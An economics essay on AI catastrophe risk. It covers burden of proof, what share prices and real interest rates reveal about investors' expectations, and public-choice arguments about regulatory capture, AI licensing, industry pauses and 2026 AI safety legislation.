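A cheap precaution can be worth taking against a much smaller risk than an expensive one, so how much evidence someone should have to provide depends on the decision. People who want money for research or inspections need to show only that the danger is plausible and that the money would probably reduce it, but they do have to say how they would spend it. In *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, Cowen criticized a one-sentence warning signed by many AI executives in 2023 because it came with no white paper or policy recommendations. He wrote that scientists who saw an asteroid coming would have specific ideas about how to deflect it. That was a fair criticism of the statement, but Aschenbrenner did make proposals, including a billion-dollar research effort on controlling AI.

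Anyone who wants to stop AI development for decades has far more to prove, because people would lose whatever medicines and wealth AI might have brought. Advocates of a halt would need good evidence that the danger is large, that a halt would work, and that less drastic measures would not. Cowen's request for a model with explicit assumptions is reasonable for a decision like that.

A company that wants to release a much more powerful system should have to provide evidence that it is safe. The company knows the most about the system and profits from the release, while other people bear much of the risk. American drug companies have to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it, and nobody has to model in advance how it might kill patients.

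A track record alone will rarely be enough. Suppose a short delay would cost an AI company $2 billion and would let it find and fix a flaw that could do $1 trillion of harm. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of that harm is above 0.2%. To show by trials alone that the risk is lower, the company would need about 1,500 realistic trials without a disaster. If it cannot run that many, it has to offer other evidence, such as an explanation of why the system behaves as it does or proof that people could contain it if it went wrong.

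## What market prices can reveal about AI risk

Market prices are another possible source of evidence, and one that does not depend on what AI companies choose to disclose. If many well-informed investors expected AI to cause a disaster, their trades should affect the prices of shares and bonds long before it happened. Tyler Cowen therefore keeps asking people who predict doom why they don't bet on it.

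### How information gets into a price

Suppose a drug company's shares will be worth $100 if a trial succeeds and $20 if it fails. If investors think the chances are even, the shares will trade at around $60. A scientist with good reason to think the drug works can expect a profit from buying at $60, and her buying pushes the price up. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices reflect the available information because anyone who spots information missing from a price can make money by trading on it. Prices can still be wrong, but investors should find it hard to tell in which direction.

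In February 2026 a viral essay, written as if in June 2028, described AI replacing so many office workers that consumer demand collapsed. Share prices fell at about the same time. In the podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, takes this as a sign of how far ahead investors look. But he doubts the essay's reasoning, since someone would still receive the income from AI. So if the essay caused the fall, investors were looking years ahead but reacting to a bad argument.

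### Cowen's challenge

The simplest way to bet on a fall in share prices is to sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen recommends a safer bet: buying put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. If that price is far below the current one, the option is cheap and pays off only in a crash. Cowen suggests that worried people spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and keep the rest of their savings invested as usual.

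Cowen was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Chivers thinks betting against shares would be a terrible idea if the economy booms and pointless if everyone dies. Cowen replies that in most bad scenarios people would become very alarmed well before everyone died, and put options would pay out then. He suspects that people who don't buy them sense, deep down, that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

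The blog Strange Loop Canon reports that some people worried about AI say they have already acted on their beliefs by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and got rich. Cowen does not accept this, since someone who is completely wrong about AI can still earn a normal return from owning shares. Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, finds that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI safety is mostly optimistic. Some recommend options that pay off if the whole stock market rises sharply, which is consistent with their views if they expect AI to make companies very profitable before it becomes dangerous.

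Someone who fears a catastrophe may also find the puts a poor investment. Suppose a put costs $5,000 and pays $100,000 if shares crash within a year, and the chance of a crash from ordinary causes is 3%. The buyer gets back $3,000 on average, and the seller keeps the difference as payment for taking the risk. Now suppose the buyer sees a 10% chance of AI catastrophe over the next ten years and thinks shares would crash first in half of those cases. That raises the yearly chance of a payout by about half a percentage point, so she expects to get back $3,500. She might buy anyway, as people buy fire insurance, but refusing would not show that her fear is insincere. If she put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, she would expect to get back about $6,300, which is more than the put costs, so Cowen's question would be much harder for her to answer.

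### Why shares are a weak test

A bet against shares cannot pay off after human extinction, and it may not pay off beforehand either. An AI capable of taking over would also be extremely useful to businesses, so share prices might keep rising until it took over. A short seller who had sold $10,000 of borrowed shares would need $20,000 to buy them back if their price doubled. She would profit only if other investors became frightened while there was still time to trade.

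Investors' expectations are also hard to infer from share prices. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish point out that the company that builds transformative AI might not be listed on a stock exchange. OpenAI, for example, was not listed when they wrote. Governments might also seize the profits. Good news about AI raises share prices while fear of extinction lowers them, so the two effects could cancel out.

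### The interest-rate test

Chow and colleagues propose looking instead at real interest rates, meaning interest rates after subtracting inflation. A person who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to her then. A person who expects to be dead has little reason to save either. In both cases borrowers have to offer more interest to persuade people to lend. Roughly,

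*r* = ρ + δ + γ × *g*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much people prefer having things sooner), δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and γ again measures how fast extra consumption loses value. The table assumes that γ is 1.

| What people expect | Impatience | Yearly chance of extinction | Growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
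| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Ordinary growth, with a risk of extinction | 1% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Safe but explosive growth | 1% | 0% | 30% | 31% |

This test can detect either hope or fear about AI because both would raise the rate, but a high rate would not show which was responsible.

Chow and colleagues check the link between growth and real interest rates using surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth expectations by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 points, with an average of about half a point. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates were also followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. At half a point per point of growth, an expected jump in growth from 2% to 30% would still raise rates by about 14 points.

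That is a long extrapolation, since hardly any of these countries could have expected growth near 30%. Changes in expected growth also explained only 1 to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates, so rates move mostly for other reasons.

Their evidence on the risk of death comes mainly from individuals. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But the people studied faced risks to their own lives in a world that would carry on. The evidence is mixed on whether fear of nuclear war made whole countries save less.

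### Where rates stand

On 31 March 2026, Halperin said that the real interest rate on 30-year American government bonds was 2.75%. This was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but still within the normal historical range. Long-term rates had risen by three to four percentage points since the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic. He thinks this was probably because central banks were fighting inflation, and that AI companies' borrowing to build data centres is probably pushing rates up too.

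Halperin concludes that investors do not expect growth of 30%, or even 10%, any time soon. He does not think interest rates could reveal whether they expect 5%. In an earlier version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish said that low rates mean either that transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come. They consider efficient markets a reasonable starting assumption, which favours the longer timeline.

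### What AI companies' spending implies

Company managers seem to expect more from AI than bond investors do. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $381 billion in 2025 and forecast about $755 billion for 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how much more productive AI must have become for such spending to make sense.

They estimate that the companies owned $620 billion of equipment before the boom and that a quarter of it wears out each year. In their model, if productivity rises by a factor of *x*, the companies want *x* times as much equipment. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027 they must therefore replace one year's wear on the old stock, expand it, and replace three years' wear on the larger stock:

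620 × (0.25 + (*x* − 1) + 3 × 0.25*x*) = 2,452.

The right-hand side is actual and projected investment over those years, in billions of dollars. Solving the equation gives an *x* of about 2.7.

Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. By 2030, AI has added about 5% to GDP if neither jump happens, 20% if one does, and 58% if both do. They acknowledge that the investment could be a bubble, like the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Several companies may also be building for the same customers, though only one company can win them.

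Their most useful result for the interest-rate test is that even large expected gains from AI may hardly move rates. In their model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, but it comes in jumps that nobody can predict. People want to save less because they expect to be richer, but they also save more as a precaution because they are unsure how rich they will be. So with a fairly typical level of risk aversion, the real rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Faster growth would also make American government debt easier to repay, which could lower the yield on government bonds by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points and hide most of that rise.

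The model includes economic disasters but not extinction, so we can't use it to infer whether the companies' managers consider AI safe. A company that cared only about profit would invest about as much even if it thought AI had a small chance of killing everyone, because its shareholders would lose everything in an extinction whether or not it had invested.

### When AI lowers interest rates

So far, news about AI seems to have pushed interest rates down. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looked at US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and remained lower about six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

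In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average AI release either lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome could be extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters. Perhaps each release led investors to expect a less strange future than they had feared or hoped for. But bond yields could also fall in the same way if AI mainly enriches people who save a lot, or makes government debt safer. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

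Economic models also differ on whether transformative AI should raise or lower interest rates. Maresca (2025) found that expectations of transformative AI could raise them well before any breakthrough. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a newer paper by the same economist, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. This could happen if the gains go to shareholders, while people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more.

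Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, such as a treatment that adds decades to life, extra money stays valuable, so people still have a reason to save. Growth might then leave rates unchanged, although a risk of extinction would still raise them.

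The risk of a catastrophe with survivors has the opposite effect to extinction risk. People who fear a disaster that would leave them much poorer want savings to fall back on, which lowers the interest rate. When γ is 1, a 1% yearly chance that consumption halves lowers the rate by about one percentage point, which is as much as a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it. If investors put the chance of each at 1% a year, the rate would therefore stay about the same, even though they saw a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe.

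### Why believers may not move the price

Investors who think interest rates are too low can bet against long-term bonds. At a real rate of 2.75%, a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years costs $44. If the rate rose to 5.75%, the price would fall to $19, and an investor who had sold the bond short would gain about $25. If the rate fell to 1.75%, the price would rise to $59 and she would lose $15. Whoever lent her the bond could then demand more collateral, so she might have to abandon the bet before rates rose.

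An investor who bets against bonds because she expects AI to cause extinction depends on other investors changing their minds. A drug trial has a result on a known date, after which everyone agrees what the shares are worth. Nothing similar forces investors to agree about extinction while they can still trade. Even confident investors may therefore keep their bets small, and small bets have little effect on a bond market worth tens of trillions of dollars. Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars on the belief that another industrial revolution is coming soon, but most of that money goes into AI companies, not bets against bonds.

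During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. One study cited by Chow and colleagues concludes that investors thought a nuclear war very unlikely. Another finds that shares fell further in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles, so investors did not entirely ignore the danger. They may have judged the risk better than Kennedy did. But selling everything would have done little for an investor in New York if the missiles had been launched, so we would expect fairly steady prices whether or not investors thought war was likely.

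### How much risk a low rate can hide

Suppose every investor agreed on the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years, and nothing else changed. A 30-year bond would then have to pay enough extra interest to compensate for the chance that no one would be alive to be repaid, by the same logic as in the interest-rate test.

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Addition to the 30-year real interest rate |
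|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points |
| 5% | 0.17 points |
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | about 8 points |

The same figures apply to the chance that AI makes everyone so rich that money loses its value. With the real rate at 2.75%, most investors are very unlikely to be confident of either outcome. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of extinction by the 2050s therefore has to explain why investors disagree, perhaps because few of them have considered the question seriously. A 5% estimate is much easier to reconcile with the current rate, because even if every investor shared it, the rate would rise by less than a fifth of a point. That is far too little to distinguish from the effects of other things, which moved the rate by three points or more after the pandemic.

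## Government failure and the regulation of AI

Someone who believes AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe may still oppose new AI rules because she expects governments to make matters worse. Economists who think this way usually draw on public choice, the study of voters, politicians and regulators as people who respond to their own incentives.

### Who gains from a licence

In *The theory of economic regulation*, George Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation, which works mainly for their benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. Stigler noticed that firms with political power often ask for limits on new competitors instead of cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that want a share. By 1971, the board that regulated American airlines had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

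Because each consumer loses so little from such arrangements, consumers rarely stop them. Stigler put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more, about $25 a person. Few people will lobby over $25, but a small group of companies with billions at stake will. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson.

Requiring a licence to develop AI could protect large companies in the same way. If approval cost $20 million, it would take 20% of a year's revenue from a start-up that earned $100 million, but only 0.03% from Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026.

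Stigler's general rule is too strong. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version by Sam Peltzman, in which a regulation can improve safety overall and still favour large firms. Regulation sometimes favours small firms too. In Stigler's own figures, the smallest oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily use, and the largest 3.8%.

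In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained why harmful rules can look respectable. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support the same laws because they face no legal competition that day. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applies this idea to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful AI. Yandle says Altman may have been sincere, but points out that OpenAI would help set the standards for everyone else.

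### What a regulator cannot know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship is half empty. No central office can collect it all. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of users use less of it without knowing why. By the same reasoning, an official in Washington cannot know which hospitals and shops would benefit from AI.

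Hayek accepted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose them. Whether a model can help someone design a virus is mostly a scientific question, so his argument is weaker against safety tests than against officials deciding where people may use AI.

The people who know most about these models work for the companies that build them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a proposed framework for the most advanced AI because it leaves a government centre to develop the tests later with the firms it will be testing. The framework also relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it.

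Rules can also become outdated quickly. Suppose a rule covers only models trained with computing power above a set threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a company could match one of those models two years later with a ninth of the computing power, and the rule would not apply. Rules based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but they require agreed tests, and the institute says none exist for dangers such as loss of control.

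Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that regulators could simply copy the approval system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for drugs. One difficulty is defining the product. A drug company submits a particular compound, whereas an AI company can keep updating its model, and customers can connect it to new tools.

### Deaths that nobody counts

If the FDA approves a drug that kills a child, reporters interview the parents and Congress may hold hearings, but parents may never learn that their child died because the FDA delayed a drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from a website by Alex Tabarrok and the economist Daniel Klein, argues that officials therefore delay too much. It quotes Henry Miller, whose team at the FDA was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half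 years. His supervisor found the evidence compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

In Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), Tabarrok says that people who die waiting for a new product lie in an "invisible graveyard". He adds that people who can't get the product use substitutes that may be untested. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* applies the argument to AI, warning that cautious officials could withhold systems that would save patients' lives.

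Whether regulators should delay a new model depends heavily on the size of the disaster they fear. Suppose that a six-month delay would postpone medical advances and so lead to 50,000 deaths. If the disaster would kill 10 million people, the delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, the delay needs to lower that chance by only a little more than one in 160,000. Most medical chatbots pose no such danger, so the case against making all of them wait for approval is strong, but the case against testing the few most capable models is much weaker.

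*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* also argues that blocking a good drug may be a worse mistake than approving a bad one, because a bad drug leads to complaints and lawsuits and is then withdrawn. This reasoning fails for AI catastrophe, because a government can end a delay at any time but cannot withdraw an engineered pathogen.

### Power in the hands of the state

Regulation can also give governments too much control over AI. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, considers AI "too powerful to centralize". In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Britain's government then began to assess how losing access to the best models would harm the country. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*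 (2026) reports that by July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both received government approval before widely releasing their newest models.

This argument is directly relevant to catastrophe, because citizens might be unable to remove a government that controlled the best AI and no longer needed human soldiers or taxpayers. But anyone who finds that plausible already believes that AI could be extremely dangerous.

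### Why bad regulation does not mean a small danger

Expecting governments to regulate AI badly is a reason to worry more about catastrophe, though people often conclude from it that there is little to worry about. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe without regulation, and good regulation would halve that chance. Someone who thinks regulation is equally likely to be good or useless should put the risk at 3.75%. If public-choice economists then convince her that it will be useless, her estimate should rise to 5%.

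Her support for regulation may reasonably fall, since useless rules still cost money. Even then, she has to compare imperfect rules with an imperfect market. Economists have warned since the 1960s against comparing either one with an ideal version of the other.

The theory of regulatory capture could affect an economist's estimate of the danger if her main evidence came from companies that stood to gain from regulation. Yandle's bootleggers make money from Sunday closing laws whether or not alcohol is harmful, so their support for the laws is no evidence either way about the harm. It would therefore help to know whether AI companies profit from the rules they request, and whether other people give the same warnings.

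### What AI companies asked for in 2026

Altman's request for licences in 2023 fits the capture story, but by March 2025 leading AI companies had stopped asking for regulation and were promoting policies for growth and for beating China (Axios, 2025). They changed course again after the incidents of summer 2026. Writing for OpenAI on 9 September, Chris Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The rules OpenAI wants include evaluations that a model must pass before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

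OpenAI also backed four California bills, two of which, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law that day. The company said in a blog post, quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, that it had not previously endorsed some of the four but had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Who has to do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
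| National rules | Tests, outside assessments and incident reports for the most capable models | The leading AI companies |
| SB 813 | Standards for designating independent evaluators | The state |
| AB 1405 | A register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence | The state and auditors |
| AB 1864 | Checks on orders for potentially dangerous genetic material | Companies that make it |
| SB 1119 | Child-safety audits of companion chatbots | Chatbot operators |

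These positions are weak evidence of capture. None of the four bills would limit who may develop AI. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that OpenAI wants the national rules to spare start-ups and small developers, although they would apply to a start-up just as it became a serious rival. The bills are also a poor test of whether OpenAI is willing to make sacrifices, because SB 813 does not force any developer to hire an evaluator.

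On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press. It does not fit Stigler's theory well, because an accord without legal force is a poor way to keep out competitors. But it could help the companies avoid stricter rules. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, The Irish Times' reprint of a Financial Times column, considers this motive among others.

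### When a pause looks like a cartel

People suspect self-interest most when companies ask to slow down together. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that the industry "pace the frontier", Sacks told him and Altman to go ahead without "pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel" (reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026)). Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

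A joint pause could be profitable. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who explains that companies recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Suppose a leading model earns $1 billion a month for three months, until a rival overtakes it. If all companies agreed to a six-month freeze, the model could earn $9 billion instead of $3 billion. The company would give up some revenue from its next model but would also save the cost of building that model.

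The lawsuit poses a real legal risk to the companies. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that when competitors agree to limit output, American courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The commitments and checks that would make a pause work would also prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. A company can lawfully pause alone, but others may overtake it. For Felstead, the cleanest solution is a law that requires every company to stop when its models reach specified danger levels.

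Whether a pause protects the leading companies depends on its design. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is six months behind the best. He says in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. That is likely if every company has to stop where it is. If the limit applied only to models more capable than today's best, his institute could use a six-month pause to catch up. Companies that wanted a cartel should prefer the first design, so which design companies support would be evidence of whether they want one.

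### Scott Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that AI companies did not invent the danger to win favourable regulation. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was only 5%, but even a researcher who gives that estimate is far from dismissing the risk. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares. Economists generally trust what people do at their own expense more than what they say, so resignations like these deserve some weight.

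Alexander also shows that the warnings are older than the companies. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and wanted governments to regulate it.

This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, though they could still be wrong. Alexander's reply shows that regulatory capture is a poor reason to dismiss the danger, but not that the proposed rules are good. People who sincerely fear the danger can still favour whichever remedy suits their company.

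### Interests on the other side

Opponents of regulation have interests too. Sacks is an investor, and Bellamy's institute competes with the companies that want to slow down. In 2025 Silicon Valley investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million, to oppose strict AI rules. Yandle's theory also fits this campaign, because people who sincerely worry about freedom or China give moral support to companies that would profit from fewer rules.

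Stigler's reasoning can also imply that there will be too little safety regulation. AI companies are few and well organized, unlike the rest of the public, who might die in a catastrophe. The companies would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster, and politicians who prevent one get little credit. In *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, published in Faster, Please!, James Pethokoukis says he has long doubted that government would do much to slow AI. He cites political polarization, AI's economic benefits and competition with China, which are all reasons to expect neglect rather than excessive caution.

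### Trust in institutions without trust in government

Economists who expect institutions to adapt to AI often expect governments to regulate it badly. These views are consistent if they think markets, courts and social norms adapt but legislatures do not. Yandle would let AI develop within property rights and judge-made law. Sacks thinks companies already have reason to be careful, because customers avoid unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could lead to huge lawsuits.

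Markets and courts work well for common, limited harms. If an AI system gives bad tax advice, customers can leave and courts can award damages, even if Congress didn't anticipate the problem. But customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, and courts usually act after the harm, when the company may be unable to pay for it.

Some of the best examples of institutions adapting involve governments, which grounded the Boeing 737 MAX and agreed to protect the ozone layer. Anyone who relies on these examples has to accept that governments sometimes succeed, and then explain why they would fail with AI. One possible answer is that governments act well once a danger is visible and well understood, but that does not help with a catastrophe that gives little warning.

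### When slower adoption pays

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask when a well-run government should slow the adoption of a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to cause a disaster. In their model, people learn about the danger over time, and firms that have adopted the technology may find it hard to stop using it. The best policy is to start slowly and adopt faster as time passes without a disaster. If the damage would grow with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. Without regulation, firms adopt too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage.

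Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has shown that whether to delay a risky technology depends on how people learn about its dangers. Suppose a technology is worth 10 a year but has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would do 200 of damage in general use. If laboratory tests would reveal the flaw within a year, waiting forgoes 10 and avoids an expected loss of 20. If only real use can reveal it, waiting teaches people nothing, and they would do better to try the technology in a tenth of the economy first. The trial would bring in 1, carry an expected loss of 2, and expose any flaw before everyone else adopts the technology. Gans finds that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

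A small trial helps only if it limits the damage, which is a reasonable assumption for lost jobs or faulty medical advice. But an engineered pathogen could be just as deadly even if only a tenth of firms used AI. For dangers like that, governments would need to restrict access to the most capable models or require tests during development.

Both models also assume that the government wants the best outcome and knows the odds, which Stigler and Hayek would doubt. But some useful rules require less of officials. If companies had to report serious incidents, for example, everyone could learn from them without the government having to decide how fast AI should spread.
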